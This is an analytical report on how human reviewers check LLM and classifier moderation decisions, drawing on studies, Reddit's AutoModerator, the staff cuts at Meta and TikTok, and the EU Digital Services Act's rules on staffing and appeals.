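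In the German reporting experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues, described earlier, some people saw arguments for and against several legal provisions, and others saw a single suggestion. When the AI was wrong, those who saw the arguments chose the right provision more often, by 28 percentage points. When the AI was right, 82% of them chose the right provision, against 87% of those who saw one suggestion, but that difference was too small to be reliable.

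If both differences are real, the better format depends on how often the AI is wrong. The two formats produce equally many correct choices when the AI is wrong about 14% of the time. Above that rate, arguments on both sides produce more correct choices. They also take longer, with a median time of 236 seconds when the AI was right, compared with 204 for a single suggestion.

When the AI was wrong, Sekwenz and colleagues gave the wrong provision the stronger arguments and some of the others little more than placeholder text. People still did better than with a single suggestion. The lack of a preselected answer may have helped them more than the arguments did, but the experiment can't separate the two effects.

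Neither kind of help reliably improved the reasons participants wrote for their own reports. A person can pick the right rule with an AI's help without explaining the choice any better. Picking better rules also did not lead participants to choose milder measures. When the AI suggested an overly broad provision, 92% of those who saw several sets of arguments still chose a severe measure, compared with 82% of those who saw one suggestion, a difference that could be due to chance.

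| Format | Evidence in its favour | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict with reasons | Quicker than arguments on both sides when the AI is right (Sekwenz and colleagues) | People follow it when it is wrong, or agree more without becoming more accurate (Sekwenz and colleagues; Bansal and colleagues) | After the reviewer has recorded her own decision |
| Highlighted evidence only | Saved professional moderators 7.4% of their time without a loss of accuracy (Calabrese and colleagues) | Can draw attention to violent words and away from the context | Long posts and videos |
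| Arguments on both sides | More correct choices when the AI is wrong (Sekwenz and colleagues) | Takes longer, and one side may be padding | Disputed cases and rules that are easy to confuse |

None of these experiments compared all three formats on professional reviewers, so the last column is based on judgement. Highlighting is safest if it marks evidence against a violation as well as evidence for one. For example, a tool that highlights "I'll kill you" should also highlight "he told me" before it.

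### Easy cases and hard cases

Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, argues that researchers pay too much attention to whether LLMs reach correct verdicts. Easy cases, such as obvious spam, have a right answer, and users want it quickly. But reasonable people disagree about hard cases even after thinking about them. At least one justice dissented in 26 of the 43 free-speech cases that the US Supreme Court decided in the two decades to June 2024. Huang thinks a platform has to justify its decisions in hard cases and let users take part in the process, because claiming that the decisions are correct can't make them acceptable.

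A case can be hard for several reasons:

- The facts or context are unclear. "William is such a Cheesehead" is friendly if William supports the Green Bay Packers, an American football team, but to a Dutch reader "Cheesehead" may recall a wartime slur.
- The rule is vague. Meta once removed a quotation wrongly attributed to the Nazi propagandist Joseph Goebbels under a rule against "support" or "praise" for dangerous people, and the Oversight Board objected that the rule gave no examples of either.
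- Two rules or values conflict. Facebook removed the famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam because it showed a nude child, then restored it for its historical importance.
- The wording of a rule leads to a bad result. The Board found that Facebook had applied its rules correctly when it removed a comment that called someone a "cowardly bot", but overturned the decision because it conflicted with the company's values and with human rights law.

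Huang's standards for easy cases are accuracy, speed and transparency, which software can often meet. Huang doubts that LLMs are worth the extra cost and delay for these cases, and sees more promise in using them to separate hard cases from easy ones, find context for human reviewers, explain decisions and help users take part. Meta reportedly uses LLMs in place of human review, which goes much further than the uses Huang favors.

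Explanations seem to have some practical value. Huang cites a study in which users who got an explanation for a removal were less likely to have posts removed later. But those users may have been more cooperative to begin with, and an explanation can teach people to avoid triggering a rule without persuading them that it is fair.

The most serious objection to using LLM reasons in hard cases is that a fluent rationale can hide the judgement that makes the case hard. For example, an LLM might write of the stranger's comment about the journalist's front door, "The comment reveals knowledge of the target's home and therefore constitutes a threat." The rule leaves open whether such a comment is a threat, but the word "therefore" makes the conclusion look settled. The model could write an equally fluent rationale for calling the comment a compliment.

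Huang partly anticipates this by insisting that an explanation counts as a justification only if it deals with the facts, the rule, the context and the user's concerns. That is a good standard, but fluency makes it harder to apply because a weak argument no longer looks weak. A reviewer can test a rationale by asking the model for the best argument for the opposite verdict. If she can't refute that argument using the rule and the facts, she should treat the matter as unsettled and escalate it to the people who write the policy. If the platform has to decide before they answer, it should tell the user that the rule was unclear.

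Sorting posts into easy and hard cases is also a problem, because an LLM that misses an exception will probably class the post as easy. Reviewers may then never see the cases in which the model's reasons most need checking. They therefore have to check a sample of the cases classed as easy, as well as those classed as hard.

### A journalist quotes a threat

Suppose a platform has this rule: "Do not threaten an identifiable person with physical harm. You may repeat someone else's threat to report or condemn it, unless your post reveals where the target lives." A local journalist posts: "After the landfill vote, a caller left this on Councillor Weber's voicemail: 'I'll burn your house down with you inside.' Police are investigating." She attaches a photograph and a link to her article.

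The LLM recommends removing the post and gives this reason: "The user writes 'I'll burn your house down with you inside.' This is a specific threat of serious physical harm to a named person, which the rule on threats prohibits." A hurried reviewer might accept this reason because it cites the right rule and quotes the post exactly. But this reviewer has already read the post and recorded a provisional decision to leave it up, so she has to find out why the LLM's recommendation differs from her decision.

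She starts with the quoted words. They are in the post, but the rationale omits the start of the sentence, which attributes them to a caller. "The user writes" is therefore literally true but misleading. Language models are known to confuse using words with mentioning them. Yadav and colleagues cite research in which models sometimes censored posts that repeated hateful words to argue against them. Quotations in a rationale can also be wrong in other ways. Kath and colleagues describe a study in which LLMs often toned down toxic language when explaining it and left out the words that mattered. The reviewer should always find the quotation in the original post and read what comes before and after it.

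Next she opens the rule, because a rationale may paraphrase it or cover only part of it. The rationale addresses the physical harm and the identifiable target, but it doesn't establish that the user is making the threat, and it omits the rule's second sentence. She should report this omission. If the platform left that sentence out of the prompt, someone can add it in a minute. If the sentence was in the prompt and the model failed to apply it, the same mistake may affect many other news reports, and engineers need to test the model on them.

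She finds the missing context outside the post. The link leads to an article that describes the voicemail and quotes the police, and the account has reported on the council for years. These details matter because someone could invent a "caller" to threaten the councillor while pretending to report a threat. If the account were a week old and the link led nowhere, the exception would be much less convincing.

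Then she looks for the strongest argument against her decision. The post spreads the threat to thousands more people, and it may frighten the councillor or give somebody else the idea. This is a reasonable worry, but the people who wrote the rule chose to allow such reports unless they reveal where the target lives. So she enlarges the photograph. It shows the council chamber, and neither the post nor the article gives an address. The exception applies, so she leaves the post up.

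The reviewer records that the user was reporting a threat and that the rationale attributed the caller's words to the user. Engineers can learn much more from this than from "model wrong". The reviewer still doesn't know what led the model to its verdict, and she didn't need to know to overrule it. It may have been the word "burn", a report from an angry user, or something else.

### Reusing the text in a notice

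Now suppose the photograph shows the councillor's house, with the number visible. The exception no longer applies, and the reviewer removes the post. Her verdict matches the model's, but she can't send the journalist the model's rationale, which is that the journalist made a threat. The actual problem is the photograph. The reviewer should write something like, "You may report this threat, but your photograph shows where Councillor Weber lives. You can post the story again without the photograph." The journalist then knows what to change and what to dispute if she thinks the reviewer has misread the picture.

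A reviewer may reuse an LLM's text in a notice if:

- she has reached the same verdict under the same rule, for the reasons given in the text;
- she has found every quotation and fact in the post or its context;
- the text deals with the exception that the user is most likely to raise;
- it admits any real doubt about what the rule means.

If one sentence in the model's text is wrong, the moderator can correct it and keep the rest. She shouldn't keep a sentence merely because it sounds official. When she sends the text, its reasons become the platform's, so she should be prepared to defend them if the user replies.

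The notice must also be truthful about whether a person or software made the decision. The DSA requires platforms to disclose automation, so a reviewer's edits to the wording must not make a decision by software look like her own. A platform also shouldn't present the rationale as an account of how the model reached its decision. Once someone has checked the photograph, the platform can truthfully write "your post breaks this rule because the photograph shows a house number", but it would need evidence beyond the model's own explanation to write "our system removed your post because it detected the house number".

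## Giving reviewers knowledge, time and authority

The reviewer who left up the journalist's report of a voicemail threat read the whole rule, checked who ran the account, spent several minutes on one post and had the power to overrule the model. Following a better checklist can't make up for a lack of knowledge, time or authority, so a reviewer's employer has to provide all three.

### What reviewers know

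Policy is the easiest part to teach, but reviewers have to keep relearning it. In *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) describes how paid moderators have to memorise complex, frequently changing policies and apply them in seconds. A reviewer who learned a rule in March may be confidently wrong about it in April. A list of posts that would now be decided differently would help her more than a revised manual.

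Language and local politics take longer to learn. According to HIIG, Facebook left up hateful and false posts about the Ethiopian professor Meareg Amare before his murder in 2021, even though people had reported them several times. During an ethnic conflict, a post that gives a man's name, employer and ethnic group can be an invitation to attack him, but a reviewer who knows nothing of the conflict may mistake it for gossip.

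A reviewer also needs to know how the classifier tends to fail. After a month on one queue, she may have noticed that it mistakes football chants for threats. That knowledge goes out of date when engineers replace the classifier, so the engineers should tell reviewers on the day of the change and show them the mistakes the new one made in testing.

Much of what a good moderator knows is hard to write down. For *Practicing Moderation*, Cullen and Kairam interviewed 18 moderators on the streaming site Twitch about how they develop "knowledge-in-action", the skill people show when doing a task but often can't fully explain. For example, a moderator might sense that teasing between regulars is about to turn into bullying, although no single message breaks a rule.

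*Re-humanizing the platform* (2020), by Minna Ruckenstein and Linda Turunen, draws on interviews with moderators to describe a "logic of care", in which moderators look after the culture of a place over time. Catching illegal or improper messages is only part of that work. A reviewer who sees isolated posts from strangers can hardly practise this kind of care. She might manage some of it if she stays with one language or community long enough to recognise its regulars and its jokes.

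The work also takes emotional skill. *Uncovering the highly skilled emotional work of content moderators* (King's College London, 2025) reports that moderators at Care Opinion, a British non-profit site where patients review their healthcare, had to manage distressing material while staying engaged enough to protect vulnerable users. A reviewer who copes by going numb may miss a patient's hint at suicide.

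Because much of this knowledge is unwritten, a platform loses it when people leave. New reviewers can learn some of it by working beside experienced ones and reading an archive of hard cases with the reasons for each decision. Neither method works well when reviewers soon leave, and the professionals in Blackwell's study described chronic burnout and frequent turnover.

Reviewers also need to look beyond the post. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, surveyed 110 Reddit moderators who together look after more than 400 communities. Although Reddit has added panels to its review queue that show the surrounding discussion and the user's history, most of the moderators still regularly left the queue to read the conversation, investigate the user or find out what colleagues had already done about the post. Reviewers would get no credit for this work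 under a target that counts only finished items.

### AutoModerator, a tool that needs looking after

Reddit's volunteer moderators have years of experience with an automated assistant that they control. AutoModerator follows rules that moderators write, such as "hold any comment that contains this word". A moderator named Chad Birch built it to help run a gaming community, and Reddit adopted it across the site in 2015. Jhaver, Birman and colleagues studied AutoModerator for *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019) by working as Reddit moderators for over a year and interviewing 16 others.

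AutoModerator saves Reddit's moderators a lot of work. About 22% of all submissions to Reddit between March and October 2018, some 17.4 million posts, were removed, according to MIT Technology Review's *Reddit's automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019). Robert Peck, who moderated two picture communities with millions of subscribers each, told the magazine he would be "lost without it". His rule for catching spam worked because he had noticed that spam accounts often put parentheses in their titles, a pattern AutoModerator could check even though it can't analyse a picture.

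The tool fails when a pattern's meaning depends on context. In 2016, for example, people wanted to discuss Donald Trump's remark about grabbing women by the genitals, but a filter for vulgar words would catch that discussion along with abuse. Jhaver told the magazine that this frustrates users, who then have to ask a moderator to reinstate their posts.

Writing the rules takes technical skill, which not every volunteer has. Mohanty's (2020) summary of the study reports that moderators took on different roles depending on their expertise. If only one member of a team understands the configuration file, the others depend on that person to correct every mistake. Even experienced users find it hard to predict what a rule will do. *ModSandbox* (2023), based on surveys and interviews with moderators who use the tool, identifies this as a main obstacle to reducing the tool's errors. A platform can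 help by running each new rule on last month's posts and showing the moderator what it would have removed.

Moderators spend some of the time that AutoModerator saves on work it creates. They have to keep updating it as users change their language, and they exchange many messages with people it has wrongly banned, according to *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024). *The effects of machine powered content modereation* (2022) used data from 156 Reddit communities and found that where machines took over part of the moderation, human moderators did 20.2% more corrective work and 14.9% more supportive work with their members. The study presents this as a larger role for volunteers as community managers, which may well be an improvement. But the result should worry a company that expects to cut an hour of human work for every hour its software saves.

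A Reddit moderator who finds that a rule removes harmless posts can rewrite it the same day or ask a colleague who knows how. A paid reviewer may see the same mistake forty times in a week and have no rule she can edit.

### How reviewers lose their discretion

Outsourcing separates the people who write the rules from those who apply them. HIIG describes companies that develop their guidelines and algorithms largely in the Global North and send much of the reviewing to countries such as Kenya and the Philippines. The platform judges the contractor by the measures in the contract, and speed is much easier to measure than good judgement.

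More than 100,000 people are paid to moderate content, and they sometimes judge thousands of items a day, according to the publisher's description of Sarah Roberts's book *Behind the Screen*. A reviewer who judges 1,000 items in an eight-hour shift has about 29 seconds for each. At 3,000 items, she has less than ten seconds, which is enough to recognise a familiar scam but not to open a link.

Low pay and distress make it riskier for her to slow down. If she can't afford to lose the job, she is unlikely to spend four minutes defending a stranger's joke. Former moderators in Kenya, who worked for Meta through outside firms, have sued the company. They described post-traumatic stress disorder and other serious mental health problems after reviewing extremely graphic images for $1.50 an hour, according to Știrile ProTV's *Avertisment din interiorul Meta*.

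Quality scores can do more harm than speed targets if they reward the wrong thing. Two reviewers might each receive 200 flags, of which 180 are right. The first confirms all 200. The second rejects 16 of the 20 wrong flags but also mistakenly rejects 4 right ones.

| | Agreement with the software | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 100% | 90% |
| Second reviewer | 90% | 96% |

If the contractor requires 95% agreement with the software, it will reward the first reviewer and send the second for retraining. The second reviewer will soon learn to confirm more flags.

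Comparing reviewers' decisions with an earlier human label may be no better. An auditor who sees the first decision before making her own may accept it, and a label made before a policy change may now be wrong. If reviewers' pay depends on matching the label, they have a reason to predict the auditor's decision instead of applying the rule.

Even a reviewer who spots a fault may have nobody to tell. In June and July 2022 Blackwell held online workshops with 33 people who worked on moderation at technology companies, universities and non-profits. The participants described workers who felt unimportant, overburdened and isolated from their closest peers. Few of them were outsourced reviewers, whose position is more precarious, so their accounts probably understate how isolated those reviewers are.

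Reviewers are also often cut off from one another. Kloiber recounts in *Care Work and Endurance* that about 50 content moderators gathered at the Berlin offices of the trade union ver.di on 8 March 2023 for the first Content Moderators Summit, and that many of them had never met. Reviewers who can't discuss their work with one another will each treat a software fault as an isolated case.

### Discretion against consistency

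A platform has a serious reason to limit reviewers' discretion, since users deserve the same treatment for the same conduct. Under a tight rule, such as "remove any post that says a named person should die", two reviewers will nearly always agree. An auditor can check their decisions from the post alone, and users can predict the outcome. An open standard, such as "remove posts that would make a reasonable target afraid", lets reviewers make allowances for journalists and satirists, but it also lets their moods, politics and prejudices influence decisions.

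The professionals in Blackwell's workshops wanted moderation to be both consistent and contextual. They also said that trying to look neutral leads to vague policies that nobody can apply at scale. Vague rules give reviewers unintended discretion and no guidance on what to use it for.

Which approach produces fewer errors depends on how common exceptions are. If the tight rule covers 1,000 posts, and 300 of them quote a threat in order to report it, reviewers who follow the rule exactly will wrongly remove those 300. If they instead judge each post for themselves and are right 87% of the time, the accuracy implied by one of the Reddit studies described earlier, they will make 130 mistakes. At that accuracy, the open standard produces fewer errors when exceptions make up more than 13% of cases.

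But the 300 mistakes have a single cause, and the people who write the policy can prevent most of them by adding an exception for reporting. The 130 have no single cause, and some consist of treating two users differently for the same sentence. The user treated worse has a fair complaint, even if there are fewer errors in total.

For common situations, a precise rule with its exceptions written out is usually better. Reviewers should still be able to depart from the rule when it is plainly wrong for a case, provided they write down why. Someone has to read these explanations, and if several reviewers depart from the rule for the same reason, that reason should be added to it. This keeps most decisions open to audit and uses reviewers' unwritten knowledge to improve the rule.

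Consistency can also matter less where communities govern themselves. Reddit's communities adapt their rules to their own subjects and purposes, so the same joke can be fine in one and forbidden in another. A platform that applies one set of rules to billions of people can't justify inconsistent decisions that way.

### Who may overrule, escalate and stop

The four conditions for effective oversight include the power to change an outcome, and a platform has to say exactly who has which power. One workable division would be:

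| Power | Who has it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Leave up or restore an ordinary post | Any trained reviewer, alone | She records a short reason |
| Clear a flag for an imminent threat to life or for child abuse | Two reviewers, deciding separately | The post stays hidden until both have decided |
| Escalate a case | Any reviewer | The time doesn't count against her |
| Suspend automatic removals under one rule in one language | The shift lead on duty | The suspension ends after 24 hours unless policy and engineering staff extend it |
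| Change a rule, threshold or model | Policy and engineering staff | They answer the reviewers who reported the problem |

The first power is broad because a mistake about an ordinary post is easy to reverse. The second is narrower because a careless decision could leave a death threat visible to its target, although the delay also keeps some harmless posts hidden. Some reviewers will at first escalate everything difficult, which may worry platforms. The remedy is to send each answer back to the reviewer who asked, so that she can decide the next such case herself.

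Shift leads need the power to suspend removals because faults also appear at night and at weekends. Wikipedia administrators have similar power over Automoderator, a tool that reverses bad edits. They can turn it on or off immediately, and editors can check its estimated false positive rate on a dashboard.

A shift lead also needs to know when to suspend a classifier. Suppose reviewers normally overturn 10% of a classifier's removals, and the platform has them check 20 random removals every hour. If the lead suspends the classifier whenever reviewers overturn six or more of the 20, chance alone will cause a suspension about once every four days. A trigger of eight reduces that to about once every hundred days, but a moderate fault may go unnoticed for longer. The platform can reasonably choose the lower trigger for news reports and the higher one for child safety.

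Without a record of dissent, the senior person's view can easily be mistaken for the correct one. The record should contain the software's verdict, the reviewer's decision and her reason for it, the final outcome, and the name of whoever changed the decision. If a supervisor overrules her, her reason should stay in the file. Someone on the policy team should read the disagreements every week, grouped by rule and language, and reply by a fixed date. *Towards Intersectional Moderation* (2023) examines how the volunteers who run Reddit's history forum r/AskHistorians dealt with differences of power, and one of its cases is a disagreement over a decision.

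A reviewer who often overrules the software needs protection, because her override rate will look unusual. Suppose she rejects 30% of flags on Urdu posts, while her colleagues reject 5% on English posts. The whole difference may come from the classifier making more mistakes in Urdu. Her employer should compare her only with people on the same queue, and have experts recheck a sample of her overrides and confirmations without seeing what she decided. If the experts agree with 44 of 50 overrides, she is finding real mistakes, but if they agree with only 20, she needs training or the rule needs rewriting.

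The platform should put this in its contract with the outsourcing firm. The contract could forbid discipline based on override rates alone, pay by time rather than by item, and let reviewers report faults directly to the platform's staff. A manager whose bonus depends on speed shouldn't be the only person who hears their complaints. The contract could also use and define four terms from Article 26(2) of the AI Act, "competence", "training", "authority" and "support".

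### A few experts or many contractors

A platform could instead replace its large contracted workforce with a small team of well-paid specialists. They could know the policy thoroughly, talk to the people who write it and spend ten minutes on a hard case. But 30 specialists working at that pace would decide only 1,440 cases a day, while a thousand contractors who spend a minute on each post would decide 480,000.

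A small team would also struggle to cover every EU language around the clock. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, before holidays and illness. The EU has 24 official languages, so constant cover in all of them would need about 100 people, even with only one reviewer on duty per language. A team of 30 would have to rely on translation or let some cases wait until morning.

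A large workforce can cover more languages and time zones, and may include people who grew up with the politics they are judging. Its weaknesses come mostly from how companies organise it. A contractor's employee in Nairobi may understand a Swahili insult far better than a specialist in Dublin, but she can't use that knowledge if she has ten seconds to decide and must meet a target for agreement.

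Contracted reviewers need specialists to answer their escalations, and specialists need reviewers to notice new slang and new faults. Two ordinary reviewers disagreed about the Pakistani parliamentary speech, and specialists settled the matter. If software takes over the ordinary queue, the specialists receive fewer questions from people who know the local context. A company that also cuts the specialists has no one to send difficult cases to.

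### The cuts at TikTok and Meta

In 2025 TikTok announced large cuts among its moderators in the United Kingdom and several Asian countries. The Ukrainian outlet Mezha reported that the cuts affected several hundred of about 2,500 employees in Britain. TikTok said they were part of a global reorganisation to concentrate the work in fewer places. It said that software already removed more than 85% of the content that broke its rules, and that it wanted to reduce moderators' workload and exposure to graphic material. The cuts coincided with preparations for a vote on unionising at the London office.

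Sparing people from graphic videos is a real benefit. The 85% figure is weaker support for the cuts, because a company that automates most of its removals may still need people for the rest. HIIG notes that the cases left to human moderators are often the most complex and distressing.

Meta cut its contracted workforce too. Also in 2025, it ended its contract in Barcelona with the Canadian company Telus, which had reviewed content for Meta since 2018. The Spanish union CCOO told the press that this affected 2,059 workers, according to Báo Gia Lai's *Meta cắt giảm hơn 2.000 nhân viên kiểm duyệt nội dung*. Meta replied that ending the contract did not reduce its capacity to moderate.

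Meta's move to LLMs in 2026 brought further layoffs, especially among outside contractors, according to The Decoder. People familiar with the plans told the *Financial Times* that Meta expected to save billions of dollars and, according to heise online, mainly wanted to help pay for its huge investments in AI. Meta denied that cost was the motive and cited better quality.

On 25 November 2026 the *Guardian* published statements by several anonymous Meta employees. One said moderation was now done by "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or even two-thirds of their staff. According to Știrile ProTV's account of the article, this employee had several times tried to raise a problem with a moderation team and found that the whole team was gone. The employee said Meta was cutting both the lower-paid contractors and the full-time staff who handled more complex cases. Even people who knew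 someone at Meta now found it much harder to reach a person who could help.

However common such cases are, the missing team is an example of a lost escalation channel. A reviewer can be allowed to escalate a case but have nobody to send it to, and this problem wouldn't show up in a count of correct decisions.

Meta answered that, on average, its latest systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and detect 10% more real violations, and that users can appeal. It also denied enforcing its rules according to people's politics. The figures come from Meta's own tests, and Infobae points out that the published accounts leave out what counted as a mistake and which languages the tests covered.

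The languages matter because the employees complained particularly about errors outside English. Suppose reviewers are wrong in 10% of cases in every language, while the new system is wrong in 8% of cases in the languages that make up nine-tenths of the work and in 15% of cases in the rest. The system's overall error rate would be 8.7%, 13% lower than the reviewers' rate. It would still make 50% more mistakes than reviewers in the less common languages, so Meta and its employees could both be right.

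According to Key4biz, Meta has also responded to older complaints about Palestinian content by pointing to tools that send posts to moderators who understand the relevant Arabic dialect. This is a sensible way to use scarce dialect knowledge, as long as Meta keeps enough moderators who have it.

### What Article 42(2) lets outsiders see

European law gives outsiders some means of checking whether such people are still there. Under Article 42 of the DSA, very large platforms must publish their moderation reports at least every six months. The second paragraph requires them to give:

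- the number of people they dedicate to moderation for their EU service, broken down by official EU language, including those who handle notices of illegal content and complaints;
- the qualifications and language skills of these people, and the training and support they receive;
- the accuracy indicators for automated moderation, also broken down by official language.

The reports must also contain the average number of monthly users in each member state, so a journalist could work out how many Danish users there are for each Danish-speaking reviewer. She could also compare reports from before and after a round of layoffs. If the number of Polish-speaking reviewers has halved and the error rate for Polish has risen, she has good reason to question the company, though not proof that the layoffs caused the rise.

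Adding up the figures for each language can exaggerate the workforce, because a reviewer who speaks three languages may be counted under each. "Qualifications" might mean a law degree or a two-week course. The breakdown covers only official EU languages, so a platform needn't report how many of its reviewers read Arabic, Turkish or Urdu, although millions of people in the EU speak them.

Article 42(2) also doesn't require platforms to disclose how many seconds a reviewer has for each post, whether agreeing with the software raises her score, or how often anyone answers her escalations. A platform could report 200 qualified, well-trained Polish speakers even if none of them could restore a post.

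## Reviewing appeals against automated decisions

The DSA most clearly requires human involvement after a user complains. Article 20 obliges platforms to run an internal system for challenging moderation decisions, such as closing an account, hiding a comment or refusing to remove a reported post. If a complaint shows that the decision was wrong, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. In every case, it must give the person its reasons and tell them where else they can seek redress. The article's sixth paragraph, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms to decide complaints under the "supervision" of suitably qualified staff and "not solely" by automated means. Lawyers can disagree about whether this requires a person to look at each complaint.

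### Two readings of Article 20(6)

In their Verfassungsblog article, Griffin and Stallman argue that the law does not require a person to look at every complaint, although most users would expect this. They argue that the word "supervision" allows staff to oversee the system as a whole. They also cite Recital 58, which calls for complaint-handling systems that are "subject to human review where automated means are used". Grammatically, they argue, this phrase applies to the systems rather than to each complaint. Qualified staff could therefore study representative samples of decisions, trace errors to their causes and correct the software. They would fully review the most serious measures, above all the removal of accounts.

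Griffin and Stallman's other reasons are practical. YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months, and any of those decisions could have led to a complaint. Facebook's 15,000 moderators were already overworked in 2024, when the paper was written, and Griffin and Stallman expected extra cases to cause more rubber-stamping. They also find it remarkable that the DSA contains almost nothing about moderators' pay, conditions or training, if it really depends on them to review every complaint.

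The article supports Griffin and Stallman less than the recital does. Its sixth paragraph covers "the decisions, referred to in paragraph 5", which are the reasoned decisions a platform sends to individual complainants. If software rejects 1,000 complaints and an expert later studies 10 of them, the other 990 people have received decisions made by software alone. Griffin and Stallman could reply that people designed and supervised the software, but that is true of all moderation software, so "not solely" would then rule out nothing. A recital can help interpret an article, but it can't remove one of the article's requirements.

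Comparisons with other laws support both a looser and a stricter reading of the DSA. Its legislators chose the word "supervision", which is looser than the copyright directive's "human review" and suggests that a person need not redo each case from scratch. But the DSA also shares the word "solely" with Article 22 of the GDPR, under which token human involvement is not enough, and a court could well read the two laws alike.

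It is safer for a platform to have a person take some part in deciding every complaint, even if some complaints get much more time than others. Software can still translate the complaint, collect the context and group similar cases. If a faulty entry in a database of banned images removes the same news photograph from 5,000 accounts and every user complains, one reviewer can examine the photograph, conclude that it breaks no rule and have the software restore every copy. A person has then judged the issue in every complaint without opening each file. Griffin and Stallman recommend something similar for tools like YouTube's Content ID, which finds copies of copyrighted works. They would have people look for faults in how the reference database identifies works rather than correct mistakes one at a time.

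### Are there too many complaints for people to read?

Far fewer people complain about moderation decisions than could. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that EU users contested about 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems in two years, and that platforms overturned around 30% of them. If each complaint took one minute to review, all the platforms together would need about 860 full-time reviewers working 1,600 hours a year. At five minutes each, they would need about 4,300, which is fewer than a third of the moderators that Facebook alone had worldwide.

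The real figure would be higher. Complaints arrive unevenly across languages, some take half an hour to review, and more people would complain if they thought it would help. Some people would also abuse the system. Griffin and Stallman warn of coordinated campaigns, and an LLM can now write a thousand plausible complaints in an afternoon. Article 23 of the DSA partly addresses this by providing for platforms to temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones, after warning them. Platforms therefore have good reason to ration reviewers' time, but the volume of complaints is a poor reason to leave most of them entirely to software.

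The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) presents the almost 50 million reversals, 30% of complaints, as a gain for users' rights. The figures show that complaining often works, but not whether people or software reversed the decisions, or whether the platforms were right to reject the other 115 million complaints.

Sampling does nothing for users whose complaints fall outside the sample. Griffin and Stallman accept this weakness when a comment is hidden but not when a user loses an account, though even then they might allow narrow exceptions such as spam and duplicate accounts. Those exceptions are risky. If the software mistook someone for a spammer, she would lose her human appeal because of the label she disputes.

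### A form with no room for an explanation

The Commission has pursued Meta over a more basic defect. It opened formal proceedings on 30 April 2024, and in October 2025 it took the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram did not let people challenge moderation decisions effectively (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). RTÉ reported that the appeal systems did not appear to let users explain themselves or supply evidence. Heise reported in *EU Commission Accuses Meta of Insufficient Complaint Reporting Systems* that Commission officials had "hundreds of complaints" about Meta's platforms. Meta denied breaking the law, and TechRepublic's *EU Accuses Meta and TikTok of Breaching Digital Rules* (2025) quotes its spokesperson as confident that the changes it had already made to its appeals process were sufficient.

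On 30 November 2026 the Commission ended the dispute over the forms by accepting binding commitments from Meta, which has four months to carry them out, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta will add a text box where users can explain their complaint and let them attach up to three files. It will also put the tool for reporting illegal content within two clicks, down from between 11 and 20, as The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports. Meta avoided a fine and said it agreed to the changes after constructive discussions, according to Fakti.bg's *Meta avoids EU fine but changes Facebook and Instagram*.

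A text box is an improvement, because without one whoever decides the appeal has little beyond what the first decision was based on. But none of the changes The Brussels Times lists concerns who reads what users write in it. If Meta gave the text to an LLM and sent users its answer, the argument about Article 20(6) would still be unresolved.

### An appeal that can change the outcome

Suppose a hacker takes over the Instagram account a potter uses to sell her work, and posts advertisements for a fake investment scheme. A classifier scores the advertisements 0.98 for fraud, and the software permanently disables the account. If the potter appeals and the platform runs the same classifier on the same advertisements, she will lose. In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Oversight Board considers appeals ineffective when they repeat the same automated process with the same inputs.

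The potter first has to be able to add new information to her appeal. She writes that she lost control of the account on Tuesday, and attaches the email that warned her of a login from another country. She also has to be able to reach the form while locked out, which is why the Oversight Board wants people to keep access to the reasons for a ban and to the means of appealing. The Board also suggests letting users attach tags to an appeal, such as "it's satire", to point the reviewer to a possible exception. Tags would help people who can't write well in the platform's language, though they should only supplement the text box.

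The appeal should go to someone who did not make the first decision. A reviewer who confirmed the ban would have to admit her own mistake to lift it. The new reviewer needs the advertisements, the rule, the potter's explanation and the account's login history. Without the login history, she would see plain fraud on an account in the potter's name and reasonably uphold the ban.

She also needs the power to act on what she finds. In this case she restores the account, leaves the advertisements down and cancels the strikes that came with them. In other cases she may think the user broke a rule but a permanent ban is too harsh. The Oversight Board criticised Meta for having no intermediate penalty for the gravest violations, and suggested long but temporary suspensions where there are mitigating factors. A reviewer who can only keep a permanent ban or cancel the penalty will sometimes keep bans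 she considers unfair.

The potter loses sales every day she waits, so the platform should put her appeal ahead of one about a hidden comment, even if the comment's author complained first. The reply with the decision should address the login from abroad, because a standard sentence about community safety would leave her guessing whether anyone had read her explanation.

The platform then has to fix what caused the mistake. The classifier was right that the advertisements were fraudulent, so if engineers label them harmless because the reviewer restored the account, they will train it to miss fraud. The software's mistake was to attribute the hacker's posts to the potter, so it should check for signs of a takeover before disabling an account. When the classifier is at fault, Griffin and Stallman want the supervisor to relabel the training examples that contributed to the wrong ban. The reviewer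 therefore has to record which part of the process failed as well as who won the appeal.

### The Oversight Board's case on disabled accounts

In 2025 Meta permanently disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers, whose owner had posted two pictures of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. The journalist had complained to Meta employees she knew. Meta removed only a post that insulted her sexually after they first escalated her complaint, and found the two threats after they escalated it again. Meta referred its decision to the Oversight Board, which upheld the ban on 4 June 2026 in its first ruling on a permanent account ban. But the Board was seriously concerned that the journalist had needed contacts inside the company, which most people in her position don't have.

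Here the target of the posts needed a second decision, though discussions of appeals tend to assume that the person appealing is someone whose post was removed. In the EU, Article 20 also covers her if a platform rejects her report, and a reviewer should treat her complaint as seriously as one from a banned user. Waiting several days for a review could be far too long for someone facing a death threat.

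The Board received more than 750 eligible public comments, mostly from people who had lost their own accounts. Many had been accused of posting child sexual exploitation material, which they denied. Others said strangers had broken into their accounts. Some had been unable to appeal, and others reported refusals within moments of appealing. A few had paid for Meta Verified, a subscription that includes access to support agents, and still couldn't get meaningful help.

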